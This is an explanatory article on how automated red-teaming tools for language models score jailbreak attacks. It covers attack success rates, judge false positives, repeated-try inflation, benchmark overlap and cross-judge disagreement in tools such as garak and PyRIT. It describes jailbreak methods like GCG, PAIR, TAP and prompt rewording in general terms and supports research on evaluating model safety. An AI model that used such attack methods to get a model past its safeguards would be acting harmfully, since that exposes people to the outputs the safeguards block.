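# Evaluator bias and benchmark overfitting in automated red-teaming tools

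## How a red-teaming tool arrives at its score

Red teaming, a term from the military and computer security, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually means writing prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People first wrote these prompts by hand, and many still do. An automated red-teaming tool is software that generates or selects such prompts, sends them to a model and scores the responses. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that worked.

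Most automated red-teaming tools take their attack goals from a fixed list of harmful requests, often a public one, and use a judge to decide which attacks worked. The judge may be a word-matching rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Both the list and the judge can distort the score. Evaluator bias is systematic judge error that shifts the attack success rate (ASR) in one direction, or favours some attacks or models over others. Benchmark overfitting is good performance on a fixed test set that does not carry over to new cases of the same kind.

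*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, describes two advantages of automation. A tool can cover more of the possible attacks than people can, and testing at scale helps to estimate how likely a failure is, since a model may respond differently each time. The quality of that estimate depends on the procedure used to produce it.

### One request from start to finish

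Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to give out a recipe for onion soup. The soup stands in for the crimes and weapons on real lists of prohibited requests.

A red-teaming tool starts with a list of behaviours, which are harmful requests that it tries to get the model under test, the target model, to fulfil. An attack generator turns each behaviour into several prompts, perhaps by rewording it or putting it in a story. The target model responds to each prompt, and a judge gives the response a 1 if it counts the attack as successful and a 0 if it does not. The tool's score is the average of these numbers.

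Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the last step so that the judge stays visible. With J for the judge, M for the target model and x₁ to x_N for the prompts, their formula is

ASR(J) = (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Changing the judge, J, can change the score even when the prompts and responses stay the same, and it often does. Erez and colleagues found notable disagreement between two judges in 22 of the 25 attack categories they tested. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the attacker's task as finding any prompt for which the judge returns "true", so its definition accounts for harm only through the judge's verdict.

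The score also depends on where a tool cuts off the target model's response. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that this length could change the ASR by up to 30% under word-matching judges. They fixed it at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

### Counting attempts or counting behaviours

"The share of attacks that worked" has two readings. ASR per attempt divides successful attempts by all attempts. ASR per behaviour divides the behaviours that the tool elicited at least once by all behaviours on the list. In this invented example the tool makes five attempts at each of four soups:

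| Behaviour | Attempts | Marked successful | Elicited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion soup | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Lentil soup | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Tomato soup | 5 | 2 | yes |
| Pea soup | 5 | 0 | no |
| ASR | | 4 of 20 = 20% | 3 of 4 = 75% |

A red-teaming tool can report how often an attack succeeds for a user who tries once or for an attacker who keeps trying. Both figures are correct, but the second tends to rise with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the tool's report gives that number. In an example from the garak documentation, the attack succeeds on 20% of prompts with one response each and on 100% within five responses.

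The choice of rule has affected well-known results. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with their best single attack text. The figure was 86.6% when they counted a behaviour as elicited if any one of several texts worked. For Google's PaLM-2, they also checked eight responses to each prompt and counted a success in any of them, while they ran the ChatGPT and Claude models at settings meant to give a single fixed response. They therefore scored PaLM-2 by a more generous rule than the ChatGPT and Claude models.

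### Scanners, benchmarks and attackers that learn

A vulnerability scanner runs a catalogue of ready-made attack categories and reports a score for each. Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, is widely used. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, who describe it in *garak* (2024), modelled it on Nmap, a program that explores a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies. A Garak "probe" holds the prompts for one kind of failure, and a matching "detector" is the judge. The target model is called a "generator". NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* (version 0.18.0) lists more than 190 probes and a default of five responses per prompt. A result such as 840/840 on that page counts acceptable responses, so higher is better, the reverse of an ASR.

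Microsoft's PyRIT, which the company's red team had used in more than 100 operations by 2024, lets users assemble their own tests from components. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe these components in *PyRIT* as stored prompts, "converters" that rewrite them, a connection to the target model, and a "scorer". The scorer may be a rule, a classifier or a generative model, and it may return true or false, a grade on a scale, or a category. Because users choose the scorer, two PyRIT scores are comparable only if the same scorer produced both.

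Standard benchmarks fix the list of behaviours, and usually the judge, so that results from different papers can be compared. Zou and colleagues published the most influential list, AdvBench, in 2023 alongside their attack. They wrote 50 harmful behaviours by hand, then had a language model without safety training produce more in batches of ten, showing it five of the handwritten examples each time. The final list has about 500 behaviours, of which Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 as distinct.

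HarmBench followed in February 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote behaviours that would break them, and filtered out requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. The list has 510 behaviours, 110 of which include an image. JailbreakBench, from April 2024, has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to expose models that refuse everything. Eighteen of its behaviours come from AdvBench and 27 from either HarmBench or a 2023 competition that preceded it. HarmBench's 200 "standard" behaviours are also modelled on AdvBench and that competition. Good results on all three lists are therefore weaker evidence than good results on three independent tests.

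*HELM Safety*, a Stanford leaderboard by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues that includes HarmBench, cites a survey of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models.

Other tools choose each new prompt based on the result of the last one. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to revise the prompts, while GCG, Zou and colleagues' method, uses the target model's output probabilities as feedback. An in-loop judge gives scores that steer the search, whereas a held-out judge scores only the final results. Mazeika and colleagues criticise the papers that introduced PAIR and TAP for using one judge in both roles, and HarmBench supplies a separate classifier for use during the search. The categories of tool overlap, since Garak and PyRIT now both include TAP among their attacks.

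### What the judge examines

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. In AdvBench, Zou and colleagues defined success as a "reasonable attempt" at the behaviour and warned that recognising one might take human judgment. Later papers mostly took a shortcut from AdvBench, counting an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, print a version with 37 phrases, which include "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" but also "Hello!", "is not" and "never". This rule counts a complete onion soup recipe as a refusal if it warns the cook never to let the onions burn, and it counts "Let's talk about something else" as a successful attack because that reply contains none of the phrases.

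Some Garak detectors instead search the response for a phrase that signals a successful attack, such as "successfully jailbroken". Derczynski and colleagues concede that detectors of this type catch a single known problem and do not generalise to new ones.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their inputs vary. Wan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on the response alone, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, also received the request. A classifier needs the request to determine whether the response fulfils it, and the moderation service flagged some refusals simply because they mentioned bombs. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, HarmBench compares passages of the response with the original instead of using a language model.

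A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Prompted judges also differ in the inputs they receive. According to Mazeika and colleagues, PAIR's judge receives the behaviour, the attack prompt and the response, while the judge for an attack called PAP receives no separate statement of the behaviour and has to infer the attacker's goal from a disguised request. The wording of the instructions matters as much as the inputs. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password, and in one transcript the judge returned "true" because the response contained "a clearly identified secret word", a test that an invented password could also pass.

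All other scoring methods are checked against human judgment, which is imperfect. The three experts who labelled responses for JailbreakBench agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

In mid-2023, word matching was the default for anyone using AdvBench. By the end of that year, several attack papers were using GPT-4 as the judge, and in 2024 the benchmarks adopted model judges too. HarmBench uses a version of Llama 2 trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, and JailbreakBench uses Llama 3 with written instructions. The main reason for the change was accuracy. On HarmBench's human-labelled responses, AdvBench's word matching agreed with people 70% of the time, while the Llama 2 classifier agreed with them 93% of the time.

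All of the older methods are still in use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers collected in June 2025. Classifiers appear in 39 of them, prompted judges in 35, word matching in 14 and human annotation in 13, often in combination. Word matching remains common in the tools themselves. Erez and colleagues classified 82% of the built-in judges in garak version 0.13.2 as rule-based, and the current garak documentation still includes a detector that counts an attack as successful whenever it finds no refusal phrase.

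### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge makes a false positive when it marks a harmless response as a successful attack, and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, which the first author had labelled by hand. The table shows the results for word matching, with that one person's labels treated as correct.

| | Labelled a success | Labelled a failure | Total |
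|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks success | 41 true positives | 27 false positives | 68 |
| Judge marks failure | 7 false negatives | 965 true negatives | 972 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as successes, 41 of 48, or 85%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it marks as successes, 27 of 992, or 2.7%. Precision is the share of marked successes that are real, 41 of 68, or 60%. Four in ten reported successes are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by about twenty to one. Garak can now report precision for its detectors, and the example output in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, dated January 2026, covers 38 of them.

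The judge's ASR is 68 of 1,040, or 6.5%, compared with 4.6% by the human labels. The judge's score is higher because it made more false positives than false negatives, which is the simplest form of evaluator bias. Equal numbers of each would have cancelled out, as happened with one of the prompted judges in the same experiment. It missed 16 successes and marked 16 failures as successes, so its ASR matched the human ASR exactly even though a third of the successes it marked were wrong.

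Raw agreement flatters a judge when successes are rare. Word matching agrees with the labels on 96.7% of these responses, but a judge that always answered "failure" would reach 95.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "success", and asks how much of the remaining distance they cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

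Chance agreement here is 89.4%, so kappa is 0.69. The judge that always says "failure" gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

### What can overfit

An attack tool overfits when its designers, or its own search, adapt it to the behaviours on the benchmark's list. Its ASR then overstates how well it would do on other requests. Zou and colleagues checked for this by optimising one attack text on 25 behaviours and trying it on 100 others. Against Llama 2, the ASR fell only from 88% to 84%. But this was a mild test, because all 125 behaviours came from AdvBench, which contains many near-repeats.

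The target model, or a safety filter around it, can also overfit. If a developer trains it on the listed requests or on well-known attack prompts, the ASR falls, but the model does not become equally robust to other requests or attacks. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, can have the same effect unintentionally. Chao and colleagues found that a popular jailbreak text from the internet worked on 90% of behaviours with the open model Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against that text. If so, the result is little evidence that the models resist other prompts. The strongest attack in their comparison still worked on 78% of the same behaviours with GPT-4.

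Judges overfit too, and this is easier to overlook. HarmBench's classifier was trained on responses to HarmBench's behaviours, and its 93% agreement with people was measured on responses to the same behaviours. On the 300 examples that Chao and colleagues assembled, agreement was 78%, with many false positives on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

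## The mathematics of judge error and reused test data

A judge that is accurate on one set of responses, as HarmBench's classifier was, can be much less accurate on another. How much its errors distort an ASR depends on what the ASR is meant to estimate, which red-teaming papers often leave undefined. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) offers a definition and compares an ASR to a survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment live for three years and 40% of those on the old one do, the figures matter mainly as evidence about future patients. An ASR is likewise evidence about requests and attacks outside the test.

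### What an ASR estimates

In this framework, a success criterion determines whether a response really is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "oracle" because testers can rarely consult it. Where a company's policy defines harm, the oracle would be the verdict of an expert applying that policy. A goal distribution is the population of harmful requests the tester cares about. A set of conditions specifies the attacker's knowledge and resources, such as access to the model's internals and the number of tries. The true rate, p, is the probability that an attack on a request from that population meets the criterion under those conditions.

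A red-teaming tool has no direct access to the criterion or the population, so it uses a judge to approximate the criterion and a list of behaviours to represent the population. Either can be a bad substitute, and the criterion itself can be poorly chosen. For example, the criterion "The response contains the word 'hibiscus'" is precise enough that a judge could apply it without error, but the resulting ASR would have nothing to do with safety.

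The framework treats an attack method as a process that takes in a model, a set of prompts and a judge, and returns a set of ways to transform a request:

(L₀, D₀, J₀) → {τ₁, …, τ_K}

L₀, D₀ and J₀ are the model, prompts and judge that the method uses while it builds the attack, and each τ is one transformation, such as wrapping the request in a story. The final score comes from a model L, a list of prompts D and a judge J, which may be the same or different. For example, a tool could develop its story on the onion soup request with one chatbot and judge, then test it on a pea soup request with a different chatbot and judge.

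Using the same model for the search and the final test is fine if the claim is about that model. If the prompts are also the same, the attack is being tested on the prompts it was tuned on. If the judge is the same, any error that helped the attack during the search can help it again in the final score. Zou and colleagues used new prompts when they tested their attack on further AdvBench behaviours. The papers that introduced PAIR and TAP used the same judge for the search and the final score.

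### When two scores are comparable

Chouldechova et al. (2024), in the workshop paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, advised against most comparisons of ASRs across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more permissive and gives two conditions that together are enough to justify a comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the true rates behind the two scores be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each score accurately estimate its own true rate.

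Their example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. But for their own method they sampled 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and sent the judge only the one that a scoring model rated most promising. For GCG they sampled one response. A model that fulfils a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap could come entirely from the number of tries.

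Chouldechova and colleagues raise a similar objection to comparing categories of harm, and it applies to any vulnerability scanner that reports a score per category. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts, so a model may face an easy test on adult content and a hard one on hate speech. The difference in ASR would then reflect the prompts.

An ASR can be invalid because of the list of requests or because of the judge. The paper examines the first problem in 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 attack methods. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven are borderline and two are harmless. Even if the judge correctly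 detects compliance with such requests, the ASR is misleading.

### From judge error to a wrong ranking

The effect of the judge follows from a short calculation. A response can earn a mark of success in two ways. It can be truly harmful and the judge catches it, which happens with probability TPR × p, where TPR is the true positive rate. Or it can be harmless and the judge gets it wrong, which happens with probability FPR × (1 − p), where FPR is the false positive rate. No response can do both, so the probabilities add:

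observed ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The formula gives the expected score, and the score in a real test also varies randomly. Wan and colleagues' figures for word matching necessarily fit the formula. A TPR of 85%, an FPR of 2.7% and a true rate of 4.6% give an observed ASR of 6.5%.

The formula can be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, which is a straight line. It starts at the false positive rate, which is what a perfectly safe model would score, and rises more slowly than the true rate. The judge therefore overstates low rates and understates high ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the measured and true rates are equal at FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For the word-matching judge, that point is between 15% and 16%. If its error rates stayed the same, this judge would overstate any true ASR below that point and understate any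 above it.

Identical error rates for two systems would at least preserve their order, provided that the TPR is higher than the FPR. The gap between them would merely shrink. Different error rates can reverse the order:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 80% | 10% | 40% + 5% | 45% |
| System B | 40% | 90% | 20% | 36% + 12% | 48% |

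B is safer than A but gets a worse score. This reversal doesn't show up in the judge's overall accuracy, which is 85% on A's responses and 84% on B's.

The order flips when the difference between the two errors is larger than the true gap. Here the judge lowers A's score by 5 points and raises B's by 8, and that 13-point difference exceeds the true gap of 10. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove the same condition for scores that a tester has already corrected with error rates averaged over other systems' output, so the ranking can still be wrong after such a correction.

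Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. It follows that the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the second system was considerably less safe.

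A judge can have different error rates for two systems even without being told which one it is grading. As Ameur and colleagues point out, systems produce different kinds of output, and some kinds are harder to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a red-teaming case in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. Both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often marked these responses as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another cause, from question answering. A judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves.

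Reversals also occur in real data, although the clearest example involves biology questions rather than attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two different judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, TPR minus FPR (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. More questions would not have fixed the error, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

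### Repeated tries

Many tools report ASR per behaviour and count a behaviour as a success if any of N tries succeeds. To test the effect of this rule, Chouldechova and colleagues ran Llama 2 chat models on the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, which Huang and colleagues had used. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, many of which differed in temperature, which controls how random the output is. For the 13B model, the ASR for a single try stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the ASR for any success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

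The two results are compatible because the same average success rate can come from different spreads of success across requests. If two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, the ASR is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. If each of the ten succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR is 20% for one try but nearly 100% for 49. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern. Fewer requests had a success rate of essentially zero, while many of the easier ones succeeded less consistently.

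The same experiment tested the effect of using one judge to both select and score responses. In one version, the judge examined all 49 responses and counted a success if it marked any of them. In the other, a separate scoring model picked the most promising response and the judge saw only that one. The ASR was only modestly lower with two models than with one. This is weak reassurance, because Huang and colleagues had trained the scorer in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two models probably share many of their errors.

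Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, without an attack and at a very high temperature. The ASR was 83%, close to the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for the best of their 17 attacks, though the two studies used different judges. The comparison is a good reason to test every attack against plain repetition, but it is less convincing as a measure of harm because this part of the paper assumes an error-free judge.

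In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that assumption. They sent 50 AdvBench requests, also unaltered, to the same model 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. Huang and colleagues' classifier, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used, gave an ASR of 80%. Word matching gave 100%, and a newer language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%. An informal manual check found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. Some responses were incoherent texts that happened to contain words from the request.

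False positives accumulate over tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly marks a harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in N tries is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

The table applies this to a model that never produces a harmful response. The last column uses the false positive rate of word matching in Wan and colleagues' test.

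| Tries per behaviour | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 24% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 75% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 94% |

If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, an attack given 100 tries per behaviour would appear to succeed on 63% of behaviours, even against a model that only gives harmless responses. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that makes no more than about one error in 2,000 responses. With the 1% error rate, ASR per attempt would stay at 1% however many tries the attack gets.

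When a red-teaming tool retries a request until the judge marks a success, the later that success comes, the more likely it is to be a false positive. Real successes on easy requests come early, so a request that is still failing after many attempts is probably a hard one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) analyzes the same effect in systems that keep generating solutions to a problem until a checker accepts one.

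### When errors are correlated

The calculation behind the 63% figure treats each try as an independent chance for the judge to err, but the tries are often not independent. A model may refuse a request in nearly the same words every time, so the judge will be either right every time or wrong every time. In the extreme case, the judge always errs on 1% of behaviours and never on the rest, and the false ASR stays at 1% however many tries the tool makes. In an intermediate case, if the judge errs on a tenth of the responses to one behaviour in ten, the average error rate is still 1%, but the false ASR after 100 tries is 10%.

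*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a general formula. It assigns each request its own probability of success and models the spread of these probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests with no success after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero. The formula can also be applied to false positives. If the false-positive rate averages 1% across behaviours but is below 0.1% for two-thirds of them, the formula gives a false ASR of 22% after 100 tries.

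Feng and colleagues developed the formula to predict attack success. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that rankings depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that was behind after one try was ahead after 15. But their data are a judge's verdicts, so the formula projects the judge's false positives along with the real successes.

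Correlation between a judge's errors slows their accumulation but makes them harder to remove. Running the same judge several times on a response and taking the majority verdict helps only where the judge is right more than half the time. Ameur and colleagues note that where the judge is usually wrong, a majority vote makes it wrong more often. Correlation also depends on the attack. Resampling one prompt tends to repeat the same error, while a tool that rewrites its prompt at every try gives the judge more separate chances to fail. A search that follows the judge's score can accumulate errors faster than if they were independent, because it moves towards whatever the judge marks as a success.

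### The best of many variants

Even with a perfect judge, a tool's reported score is inflated if it tries many attack variants on the same list of behaviours and reports the best result. Suppose 20 variants all have a true success rate of 30%, and the tool tests each on the same 100 behaviours. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If that chance variation is independent across variants, the best of the 20 will score about 39% on average. Its expected score on 100 new behaviours is still 30%.

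In general, for any fixed set of variants,

E[max ASRₖ] ≥ max E[ASRₖ]

where ASRₖ is the score of variant k on the list and E denotes the average over all the lists that a tester might have drawn. The left side is what a tool reports when it selects and scores on the same behaviours. The right side is the true rate of the best variant. Chouldechova and colleagues list these as two different quantities that papers both call ASR, and they place the headline figure of one well-known attack tool, GPTFuzzer, on the left side.

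The inflation depends mainly on three factors. It grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as the list gets longer. With 400 behaviours instead of 100, the best of the 20 variants would score about 34%. The inflation is also smaller when variants tend to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, because their scores then differ less by chance. For defences, selection lowers the measured ASR instead, so a developer who tests 20 equally good safety filters on the same list and keeps the one with the lowest ASR will overestimate its protection.

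Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in a setting without attacks. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. At each step a program scored four rewrites and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions for selection, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In runs where Hu and Tang checked every rewrite, most of those after the first made the model worse, so a program that selects rewrites using a small test has many chances to record false improvements.

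For a red-teaming tool, the corresponding measure is

gap = ASR on the development list − ASR on a held-out list

The development list contains the behaviours that the tool or its designers used to build, tune or select the attack, and the held-out list contains behaviours they did not use. A positive gap can come from lucky selection, from an attack that has adapted to peculiarities of the development list, or from one list being harder than the other. A tester can mostly avoid the last problem by splitting a single pool of behaviours at random.

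Small gaps are hard to interpret. With 100 behaviours on each list and a true rate of 30%, the gap has a standard deviation of 6.5 points from chance alone. Zou and colleagues' test had only 25 behaviours on its development list, so chance could easily produce its four-point fall. The fall therefore does not establish overfitting, though a moderate amount remains possible.

A small gap between scores on the original and new behaviours also doesn't rule out judge error. If the attack has learned to produce harmless responses that the judge marks as successes, it will probably do so on new behaviours too, and both scores will be too high by a similar amount. Detecting this error requires a different judge as well as a different list of behaviours.

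## Different judges applied to the same responses

The most direct way to measure a judge's influence on an ASR is to have a second judge mark the same stored prompts and responses, then recalculate the ASR. The target model does not run again, so any change in the ASR comes from the change of judge.

Comparing whole red-teaming tools cannot isolate the judge's effect in this way. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran Garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on the same four target models. On one of them, Cohere's Command R, the ASR for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions) was 73% with Garak, 57% with Giskard, 51% with CyberSecEval and 8% with PyRIT. Because each scanner used its own prompts and judges, the scores do not show whether Garak's prompts were stronger than PyRIT's or its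 judges were more lenient.

To check the judges, Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 responses by hand. Garak had the worst result, a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks in one category. One of its judges missed a success because it searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and the response left out the colon. A Giskard judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even where the model was offering to write unethical content. Prompted judges made different errors. PyRIT's judge identified harmful advice in one response but still marked the attack as a failure because the response also contained a refusal.

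Brokman and colleagues conclude that prompted judges were more reliable than rules, and that PyRIT's was the most reliable. The first conclusion is plausible, but their error margins seem to mix percentages with fractions. One margin is 0.01% for a group of 120 labelled responses, where a single error would be 0.8%. If the implausibly small figures are fractions, the simple averages are about 11% for Giskard, 12% for PyRIT, 15% for Garak and 16% for CyberSecEval. Prompted judges would then still be more reliable than rules, but by a smaller margin, and Giskard would rank ahead of PyRIT. The labelled sample also left out ambiguous responses, on which judges probably make more errors.

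When a second judge scores the same responses, the first judge may already have influenced which responses exist. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this happens when a tool stops trying once its judge signals a success. PyRIT's judge, for instance, decides after each reply in a longer conversation whether the attack should continue. If a lenient judge stops at a reply that only praises onion soup, a stricter judge would mark that reply as a failure, but there would be no record of whether the next try would have produced the recipe. The comparison is cleanest when the tool makes the same number of attempts whatever the judge decides.

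The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same response when it is run again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which varies the judge on a benchmark of ordinary chatbot answers, cites an experiment in which Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts still changed, mostly on close calls. The paper therefore treats only the disagreement beyond this level as an effect of changing the judge.

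### Garak with a second judge

Erez and colleagues applied the method to version 0.13.2 of Garak. They ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. Three runs per model produced about 23,000 responses. The target models ran at temperature zero, so the runs largely repeat one another, and probably only about a third of the responses are distinct.

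Garak's default judges marked every response, and so did Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, using one general set of instructions for all categories. The disagreement rate is the share of responses on which the two verdicts differ:

D = (1/N) · Σ 1{J₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ J₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

Here yᵢ is the response to prompt xᵢ, and the term in the sum is 1 when the judges J₁ and J₂ disagree and 0 when they agree. Erez and colleagues called a category unstable if D was above 5%, and 22 of the 25 were. In six categories the judges disagreed on more than half of the responses. Disagreement was highest, at 97%, for "Misleading", whose prompts invite the model to support false claims, and lowest, at 1.3%, for "Continuation", whose prompts invite it to complete offensive text.

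A high D can occur without a large change in ASR. If each judge marks 10 of 100 responses as successes that the other does not, D is 20% but the two ASRs are identical. The difference between the ASRs can be anything from zero to D. Erez and colleagues infer that the ASR in the six worst categories depends largely on the judge, which is likely, but D alone does not show it. Some prompted judges would also exceed their 5% threshold if run twice on the same responses. This matters only for borderline categories, since the rates they found were generally far higher.

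### How far to trust the 89%

When two judges disagree, at least one of them has made an error, or they define success differently. To find out which judge to prefer, Erez and colleagues added a second phase, in which GPT-5.2 judged the responses in the unstable categories again as an independent verifier. They gave it the attack's goal, the prompt and the response, but neither of the earlier verdicts. They also told it to decide in steps and not to count an attack as failed because of a refusal phrase if the response still provided the information.

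Averaged over the 22 categories, the default judges agreed with the verifier 72% of the time and Grok 89% of the time. Erez and colleagues call this agreement accuracy. It varied widely by category:

| Attack category | What the prompts try to obtain | Default judges | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
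| Divergence | Repetition that may spill training text | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | Engagement with controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | Compliance with disguised text | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| TAP | Compliance with prompts refined by a second model | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | Passages from the training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Mean of all 22 | | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The first three categories in the table account for over 60% of the improvement in the mean. Without them, the default judges would average 81% and Grok 88%. The default judge for "Misleading" scores only 2%, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%. Reversing its verdicts would raise its score to 98%, so it probably defines success differently from the verifier or has its labels reversed. Fixing this mismatch would improve the scanner more than many refinements elsewhere.

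The default judges did better than Grok in four categories. They led clearly on Leak Replay and TAP. They also led by 2 points on a category that asks for the strings used to test virus and spam scanners, and by 0.3 points on one about control codes for computer terminals. A program can often detect an exact string more reliably than a language model can.

Erez and colleagues also tried two other prompted judges, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, which averaged 85% and 82%. A majority vote of all three judges reached 88%, slightly below Grok alone. Votes tend to help when judges are about equally good and make different errors, but here the two weaker judges could outvote Grok, the best judge overall. On TAP, however, Phi-4 reached 94%, almost 20 points above Grok.

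Generating the target models' responses cost between $14 and $15 per scan, and using Grok as a prompted judge for every category added $5.25. Nearly half of Grok's input came from a single category with very long prompts. Most of the improvement cost far less. Replacing only the few default judges with the most to gain raised the mean to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents, and spending $1.66 raised it to 88.6%. The mean peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and then fell slightly, because the remaining default judges were as good as Grok or better. Erez and colleagues chose which judges to replace using the same responses on which they measured the improvement, so the peak is probably a little too high.

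All of these percentages depend on the verifier being right. Erez and colleagues checked it on 200 responses labelled by the first author. It agreed with the author on 93% of them (95% confidence interval about 89% to 96%), with a kappa of 0.85, and made ten false positives and four false negatives. The labels average eight per category across 25 categories, too few to test the verifier in any one category. Four of the ten false positives were in Encoding, where the verifier mistook partial decoding for success. If that category had about eight labels, the verifier was wrong on about half of them, so Grok's score of 73.7% there is weak evidence about Grok's behavior.

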